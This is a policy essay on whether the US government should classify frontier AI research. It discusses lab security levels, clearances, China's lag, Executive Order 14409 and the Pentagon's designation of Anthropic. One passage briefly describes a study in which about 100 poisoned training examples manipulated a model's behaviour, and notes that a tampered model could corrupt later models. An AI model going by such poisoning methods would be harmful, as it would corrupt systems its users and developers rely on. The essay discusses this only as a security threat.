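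In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

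If Ding had taken classified documents, prosecutors could probably have charged him without proving any link to the Chinese government. The threat of prison would not have been much greater, though, because each of the seven remaining counts already carries up to ten years. The State Department later also punished him by sanctioning his business network while he appealed, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

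Vetting might have done more than the threat of punishment to stop Ding. As a Chinese national, he would almost certainly not have received a clearance. But Google could have caught him without requiring clearances. He spent about a year uploading files to his own cloud account, and a lab at RAND's security level 3 should have software that detects this.

The labs probably do need the government's help to protect their research from a determined state. AI Frontiers argued that security level 5 would be too expensive for any single company, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concluded that some of the measures might be impossible without government help. Nevo proposed a national effort to reach level 5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for AI data centers in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

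The government can help companies protect their research without classifying it. Trump's NSPM-11 already offers such help and leaves the research legally theirs. Classification would let officials force security measures on a lab that declined the help, and it would stop the lab from publishing. But a ban on publishing does little against theft when the lab wants to keep the method secret anyway.

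### How many researchers could keep working?

The government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, though it grants foreigners limited access in rare cases. Frontier labs don't seem to publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of one lab's researchers were born abroad, but that presumably includes people who have since become citizens and can apply for clearances.

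Suppose the government classifies all the training research at a lab with 1,000 researchers. Assume that:

- 600 of them were born abroad, of whom 200 have become American citizens
- 5 percent of the lab's 600 citizens already hold a suitable clearance
- a new clearance takes eight months, and one applicant in ten fails or gives up
- the lab can quickly find room for 100 people in offices accredited for secret work

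| When | Researchers who could work | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 30 | Existing clearances |
| After eight months | 100 | Accredited offices |
| Once new offices open | 543 | Citizenship and failed vetting |

These inputs are guesses, but the first result doesn't depend much on how many foreigners the lab employs. If all 1,000 researchers were citizens, only 50 could work on the first day. Citizenship matters more later, because the citizens' wait for clearances ends while the 400 foreigners remain barred. A rule based on nationality alone, like the June directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models, would leave 600 people at work on the first day.

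A sensible government would phase the rules in, issue temporary clearances and exempt some existing staff. Each concession would leave secrets with people the government had not fully vetted, and the 457 researchers who never got a clearance would still remember what they knew.

#### Buildings, offices abroad and investors

The isolated buildings that level 5 requires can take years to construct and accredit. The lab would also need a secure place to train its models. Exponential View's *The classified frontier* (2026) estimated that a frontier training run needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips working for months. In May 2025 OpenAI sent the weights of its o3 model to Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Venado has roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's AI superchips, enough to run a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The government could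 accredit a company's existing data center instead, but it would have to check equipment and suppliers that the company chose without expecting such a review.

Some of the research happens outside the United States. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has its headquarters in London. If the research were classified, Google would have to move that work to America, split it in two, or hope that Britain and the United States could agree on a way to share it.

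Foreign investors would probably be an easier problem. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and under the government's rules for contractors, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't do classified work until it has dealt with that influence. But foreign-owned defense firms already do classified work by putting American directors with security clearances in charge of the business that handles it.

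Classification could make it harder for labs to keep foreign customers. Someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind them, so officials who classified a method might have to classify the weights too. The lab could then no longer run the model in an ordinary commercial data center, even for customers in the United States.

#### Slower work

The researchers who remained would have a harder job. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require a lab to restrict foreign travel, make staff report relationships, review what staff publish, and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5, nobody could work on the protected methods from home, and some staff might live on site. No researcher could have access to more than one of the most sensitive projects, a drawback in a field where people often make progress by combining ideas from different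 projects.

The security experts RAND consulted largely agreed about these costs. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth them.

In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, the former White House research security official gave two historical warnings. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff separating uranium at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project struggled because they didn't know the physics their colleagues at Los Alamos knew. And in the 1950s the United States detained and deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communist sympathies. He went on to build China's missile and space programs. The 400 foreign researchers in the example would be free to take better offers abroad, and some would be angry.

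### Weights, methods and abilities

Secrecy works best for weights because they are a file, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. The lab can limit how fast data leaves those servers and record everyone who accesses the file. When OpenAI delivered weights to Los Alamos, they traveled in locked metal briefcases with armed guards. Protecting weights gets harder when a lab sells a model to millions of people, because it then needs copies in many data centers, but this is still a fairly ordinary security problem. Classification would add little protection that good security and government advice could not provide.

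A training method may exist as code, as a design document and in the memories of everyone who worked on it, so protecting the code leaves other ways for the method to leak. Participants in RAND's workshop considered human spying the gravest threat and worried especially about employees who let things slip in conversation or at conferences. Some important ideas are short enough to explain in casual conversation. Classification restrains people through clearances, travel rules and the fear of prison, so it would probably add the most protection for methods.

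But classification can't stop rivals from having the same idea, and they know where to look once a lab has shown that something is possible. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive reasoning model and a paper explaining how it was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

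A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. Exponential View reported that Anthropic had caught three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generating more than 16 million conversations with Claude to use as training data. The labs needed neither Claude's weights nor the method behind it, so classifying the method would not have prevented this, although better checks on customers might have. To block this route completely, a lab would have to stop selling the model to the public.

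### How far behind is China?

Some estimates in 2026 put China about 90 days behind the United States. Exponential View wrote in April that an ordinary laptop could run a freely available model that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. These rough figures compare models that the public can use. The gap with the best unreleased American models, which are the ones secrecy would protect, is probably larger.

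A short lag weakens the case for classification in two ways. First, if a Chinese lab would find a method by itself within a few months, secrecy delays the lab by only those months. Second, a small lead can disappear quickly if secrecy slows American research. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead and secrecy slows its research by a quarter. In two years it would do what used to take 18 months, and a rival that kept its own pace would catch up. With a 90-day lead, the rival would catch up in one year.

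The result changes if the rival depends on theft. Suppose half of its progress comes from stolen methods and classification stops all of the stealing. Over the same two years, the rival does 12 months' worth of work while the American lab, slowed by a quarter, does 18, so the lead grows from six months to twelve. In this simple model, classification widens the lead only if it slows the rival by a larger share than it slows the American lab. Here, the theft it stops would have to supply more than a quarter of the rival's progress.

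Nobody has published a good estimate of that share. Harris and Harris believed that China could take whatever the labs discovered. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, assumed that if "some random Discord online forum" could breach Mythos, China already had. These claims are mainly about what China could do, and they don't show how much its labs rely on stolen work.

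DeepSeek is evidence that rivals don't rely entirely on American research. In early 2025, its models competed with leading American ones after training with about a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the company's own innovations, though they also listed training on other models' answers among its methods. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. The $5.6 million it reported spending covered the final training run but not earlier experiments, and analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

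Export controls on chips already protect methods indirectly, because labs with too few chips can do less with a stolen method. But methods that save computing power are most useful to those labs.

### Would secrecy make AI safer?

Outside checks on frontier models are already limited. AI Frontiers warned that auditors and lawmakers can't see the strongest models while companies use them internally. Under classification, an auditor would need a clearance, and an employee who described a dangerous experiment to an uncleared expert could go to prison. The government could clear some outside testers, and its own specialists have probed Claude for nuclear secrets. But far fewer people would be able to find mistakes, and many of them would depend on the government for access.

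Secrecy can also hide a danger from the people closest to it. In Feynman's story about Oak Ridge, workers were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the army hadn't let anyone explain to them how the material behaved. They fixed the problem after Los Alamos got permission to tell them.

Classification would also keep labs from sharing some safety research, because many methods make a model both safer and more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Labs later used it to teach chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that a rival who had stolen the technique early would have gained an advantage with every later model. That is a fair argument for secrecy, but secrecy would have left other labs building powerful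 models without one of the main tools for controlling them.

Secrecy also has safety benefits. Some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough that a small group could apply them to a freely available one. If such a technique made models much better at designing pathogens, publishing it would be reckless, and the government would have a good reason to stop a lab from doing so. A lab with a secure lead might also feel able to spend longer on testing, although classification wouldn't require it to.

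Strong security also protects against sabotage. AI Frontiers described a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's behavior by inserting as few as 100 bad examples into its training data. An intruder who did this to a model used to build later models could corrupt those too. Guards, isolated networks and vetting would make such tampering harder, but a lab can have all of these and still tell other researchers how it tests for tampering.

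Safety is a fairly good reason to keep particular dangerous techniques secret. It is a much weaker reason to keep training research in general secret, because secrecy would also hide safety problems.

### Could the government classify only a few things?

Most of these drawbacks would shrink if officials classified only a handful of discoveries. Thirty cleared researchers couldn't run the lab in the example, but they could staff one project on the scale Aschenbrenner suggested. The former White House official made a similar argument about research in general. He considers classification the most straightforward way to protect what needs protecting, and he objects to a large gray area of work that is officially open but that the government wants to keep from China.

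Officials would have to decide which discoveries are worth classifying. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reported that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a technique that saves 10 percent is worth about five weeks of ordinary progress, which is too little to justify building a secure facility. A method that cuts the requirement to a tenth, like the one in the running example, is worth a little over two years. That is several times China's estimated lag, so the method would justify a great deal of inconvenience if it stayed secret.

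The best candidates for classification would be discoveries that few people need to know, that outsiders can't infer from a product, and that would stay valuable for years. A weakness in widely used encryption meets these conditions unusually well, at least until people replace the encryption. The training method meets them poorly because the lab would want to use it in every model it trains, so hundreds of engineers might have to understand it. Limiting the method to 30 cleared people in an isolated building could probably keep it secret for longer, but the lab would struggle to use it in the products that pay for its research.

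## Does the government hold back because it thinks AI is not a weapon, or because it defers to companies?

Neither explanation is right in its simplest form, because some senior officials have called frontier models weapons and the government has punished one of the companies that build them. Officials seem to treat a few abilities of AI models as weapons and the technology in general as an industry. They defer to companies on some issues and fight them on others.

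### What officials have called AI

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly talked about AI as a business that the government might ruin. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit that February that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His remark is the clearest sign that some officials did not think of AI as a weapon, because he treated national security as a pretext.

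Officials began to talk about AI as a weapon after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was worried about companies releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos. The New York Times reported in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) that John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, thought it fair to describe AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

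Both men had reasons to use strong language, since Michael had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic a few months earlier and intelligence chiefs rarely play down threats. But any request for secrecy would have to come from these officials, and they don't sound as if they think AI is just another product.

Trump has mostly described AI as a race. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). He promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. About a week earlier, he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Ayobami, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI*). A president could say all of this about a weapon or about an industry, so it is weak evidence of why the government holds back.

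It may be a mistake to look for one belief. In LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, there is a summary of a Politico report that divided the administration into three camps in the spring of 2026:

- David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wanted the government to leave innovation alone.
- Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons.
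- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to volunteer a first look at new models.

If that report is right, the official in charge of the military already saw frontier models as potential weapons, and the government as a whole still adopted something close to the voluntary plan.

### What officials have done

The government's actions in 2026 fit the view that AI is a weapon better than its speeches do, at least for hacking. Before the executive order, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. Platformer reported that the main reason was security, though officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers as well. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the White House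 had blocked the expansion by late May.

Meanwhile the NSA was using Mythos itself. According to the New York Times, it was testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving Mythos up would have been "unilateral disarmament", which suggests that the official saw the model as a weapon.

In early August the administration told executives from the leading labs that it would review new models for risks beyond hacking. It wanted to ensure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. But the review exempted open models, which users can download and modify. An executive at one company complained that this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

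The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with the view that the government regards frontier models as weapons, because a government would normally worry most about weapons that anybody can copy. Officials can fairly reply that many of the best open models come from China and that they can't make a Chinese lab submit to a voluntary review, but this doesn't explain why they would exempt American open models too.

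The most natural reading is that officials worry about some of the things models can do, such as breaking into a network, but see the methods for building models as ordinary industrial research. An official with that view would restrict Mythos but not the method used to train it.

### Buying the weapon

An official could also believe that AI has enormous military value and still want the research to stay commercial, because buying AI from companies might be the fastest way to get it.

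Nguyen and Horowitz give the best account of this position in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as one of the largest customers for a technology that it did not design, "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He argues that because the government can't outbuild the frontier labs, it uses the contract terms and security help in NSPM-11 to gain leverage over them.

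Classification would work against this strategy. Commercial customers and investors pay for most frontier research, and the Pentagon gets the results for a small fraction of the cost. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's July 2025 Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, a small amount for a company of its size. If secrecy drove away the other customers, the government would have to replace their money or accept slower progress.

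Buying AI from companies is also quick. An official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. In NSPM-11, Trump also told the FBI and the office of the director of national intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

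If the government sees itself as a customer, it should quarrel with the labs about access, reliability and terms of use, and care much less about what they publish. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic followed that pattern closely.

The explanation accounts less well for why the government would not both buy commercial models for most purposes and pay a few researchers to do secret work on better ones. The reported encryption pause is a partial counterexample, because the NSA apparently wanted a small team of researchers to work closely with it rather than waiting to buy the results.

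### How the executive order lost 60 days

The drafting of Executive Order 14409 is the best-documented case of AI executives influencing the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

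Officials settled on a much milder draft, under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials negotiated the wording for weeks and briefed the leading companies on it. According to Kahn, at least two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, said they supported it.

Trump planned to sign the order on Thursday 21 May in front of technology executives. He called off the signing a few hours before, while some of his guests were still traveling to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

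Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks had left his White House job in March to help lead a council of outside science advisers, but he still attended briefings on the order. Earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose it, but he then told Trump that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice and that a later president might make it compulsory. Semafor reported that the campaign against the order also won over staff in Vance's office and officials at the National Economic Council, whose director had just proposed licensing.

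The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives much of the credit to Wiles and Bessent, along with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI firms also told the administration that their models were getting more powerful and that the administration could not delay the order forever. On the night of Monday 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough industry support. He signed the order the next day, with few other substantive changes.

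CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the episode as support for the view that technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. The episode is the strongest evidence that the government defers to companies, because the president canceled a signing ceremony after a few phone calls and signed later, when he thought enough of the industry agreed.

But the executives won less than it might seem, because the draft was already voluntary and a company that disliked a 90-day review could have refused it. The industry was also divided. Trump first did what Meta and xAI wanted, then signed something that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed. Even if he was deferring to the industry, we can't tell from this which part of it he would follow next time.

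Deference to companies is also hard to separate from Trump's own views. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks may have been telling the president what he already believed, and the order might have shrunk without any calls.

Both versions dealt with access to finished models, and no public account of the drafting mentions a proposal to make research secret. The episode suggests that the White House would listen if the companies objected to such a proposal, but it doesn't explain why nobody made one.

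#### Money and jobs

Political spending may help explain why the executives' calls got through. CSIS noted that political groups were spending millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections while states considered hundreds of AI bills. Marc Andreessen, whose story about secret mathematics became popular, was a large donor to groups supporting Trump. Companies also depend on federal money. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their government contracts.

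People also move between government and industry. Sacks went from venture capital to the White House, and then to an advisory post that left him with easy access to the president. A former counsel to Vance is now a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR. In its analysis of the signed order, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

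None of this is strong evidence about classification. Money and friendships give people access to officials, but the companies and investors with access wanted different things, and there are too few examples to show a pattern. Sacks's influence in May is much better documented than the influence of any donation.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence that it does not simply defer to companies. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to drop those limits. Anthropic refused on the second day.

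The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Trump and Hegseth responded by labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products, and banning defense contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military". On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

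Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the reasons Michael gave in his memorandum. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the new terms and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

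#### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. She saw no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

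On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation 2–1, applying a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic retrains Claude for each new version, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not simply keep using an old one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion and not a company that openly enforces its contract terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

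Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree. The court had not yet announced a decision, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remained in place, as did Lin's ruling against the other designation.

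#### What the fight was about

A government that habitually deferred to AI companies would not have done this. Other companies noticed, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the appeals court's decision "troubling" in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Yet the government still seemed to depend on Anthropic while punishing it. The NSA kept using Mythos. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to ignore the instruction for now.

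The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that it did not see the company's research as a weapon. As far as the public record shows, Hegseth demanded freedom to use Claude and never asked Anthropic to keep its training methods secret. When Anthropic refused, he pushed the company out of defense contracting, where the government has the clearest legal right to classify a lab's work. An official who saw those methods as something like bomb designs would surely have wanted to bring the lab further into defense work.

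### The best evidence for and against each explanation

The table includes the buying explanation, along with the legal barriers that earlier sections described.

| Explanation | Strongest evidence | Strongest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Officials don't see AI as a weapon | Lutnick's dismissal of national security as a guise for regulation | The White House's refusal to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos |
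| Officials want AI's military value and expect to buy it | The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, with no known demand for secrecy | The NSA's reported attempt to bring code-breaking research under its own supervision |
| Law and practice stand in the way | The Commerce Department's use of an export power that fit the June case badly | The lack of any known program to commission training research and classify it, which the law allows |
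| The government defers to companies | The cut from 90 days to 30 after executives objected | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |

Most of the evidence against deference comes from how the government treated one company. Kahn noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, but that the government had not examined OpenAI's plans to expand access as closely. Perhaps officials defer to the companies they like, though even OpenAI had to wait for permission to release GPT-5.6.

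### Why the absence of classification says little about belief

The law makes it difficult to classify frontier AI research, so officials might not have classified it even if they thought AI was a weapon. The lack of classification therefore doesn't show that they think AI is not a weapon.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that if officials think AI is a weapon, there is still an 80 percent chance that the research stays unclassified because of legal barriers. If they do not think so, the chance is 98 percent. The evidence then favors the second belief by the ratio of the two:

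0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Someone who started out thinking the two beliefs equally likely should become only slightly more confident, going from 50 percent to about 55 percent, that officials don't see AI as a weapon.

The answer depends heavily on the estimated 80 percent chance that officials would leave the research unclassified even if they thought AI was a weapon. A critic could say this is too high, because alarmed officials would find a way around the barriers or persuade Congress to remove them. If the figure were 40 percent, the ratio would be about 2.5, and the same person should become 71 percent confident that officials do not see AI as a weapon. The lack of classification is therefore good evidence of what officials think only if they could have classified the research when they wanted to.

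Another year without classification would not add much evidence either, because the same laws would still be an obstacle.

### Observations that would tell us more

Officials' actions are more useful evidence when the law does not restrict them. Officials who thought general training methods were weapons would have a strong reason to commission secret research on them. The lack of any known program is better evidence that they don't see these methods as weapons than the absence of a general classification. But it isn't conclusive, because a program could exist in secret or the labs could have turned the money down.

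Admiral Inman complained publicly when the law gave him too little control over cryptography research. If legal barriers were frustrating officials today, some of them should be making similar complaints or requesting new powers. Instead, Trump signed an order with a clause ruling out mandatory licensing under its testing section, and his chief of staff publicly corrected an adviser who had suggested licensing.

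Congress has asked for more than the executive branch has. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the defense secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But that bill is about overseeing suppliers, and the senators proposed it themselves. The executive branch's silence is evidence against the idea that officials want to classify AI research but can't. It is equally consistent with officials seeing no need for secrecy and with their not wanting to upset the companies.

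Restrictions that cost a company real money are the best evidence of what officials believe, because a government that saw AI as an ordinary industry would rarely impose them. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a restriction like the one on Mythos is 50 percent likely if officials think a model is a weapon and 10 percent likely if they don't. Seeing one then multiplies the odds that they think so by five, which outweighs the factor of 1.2 in the other direction. Someone who started at even odds and took both into account would be about 80 percent confident that officials see such models as weapons.

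The government's feud with Anthropic makes this test somewhat less reliable, because officials might have restricted Mythos partly out of hostility. Allowing for that would perhaps raise the 10 percent to 25 percent, which would lower the factor from five to two. The delay to GPT-5.6 avoids that problem, but it lasted only about two weeks and may have done OpenAI little harm.

A long and expensive restriction on a company the president likes would be much more informative. If the government delayed a Meta or xAI model's release for several months because of its capabilities, neither deference nor a feud would explain it well. If officials also asked the company to stop publishing how it trained the model, they would be treating the research itself as a weapon.
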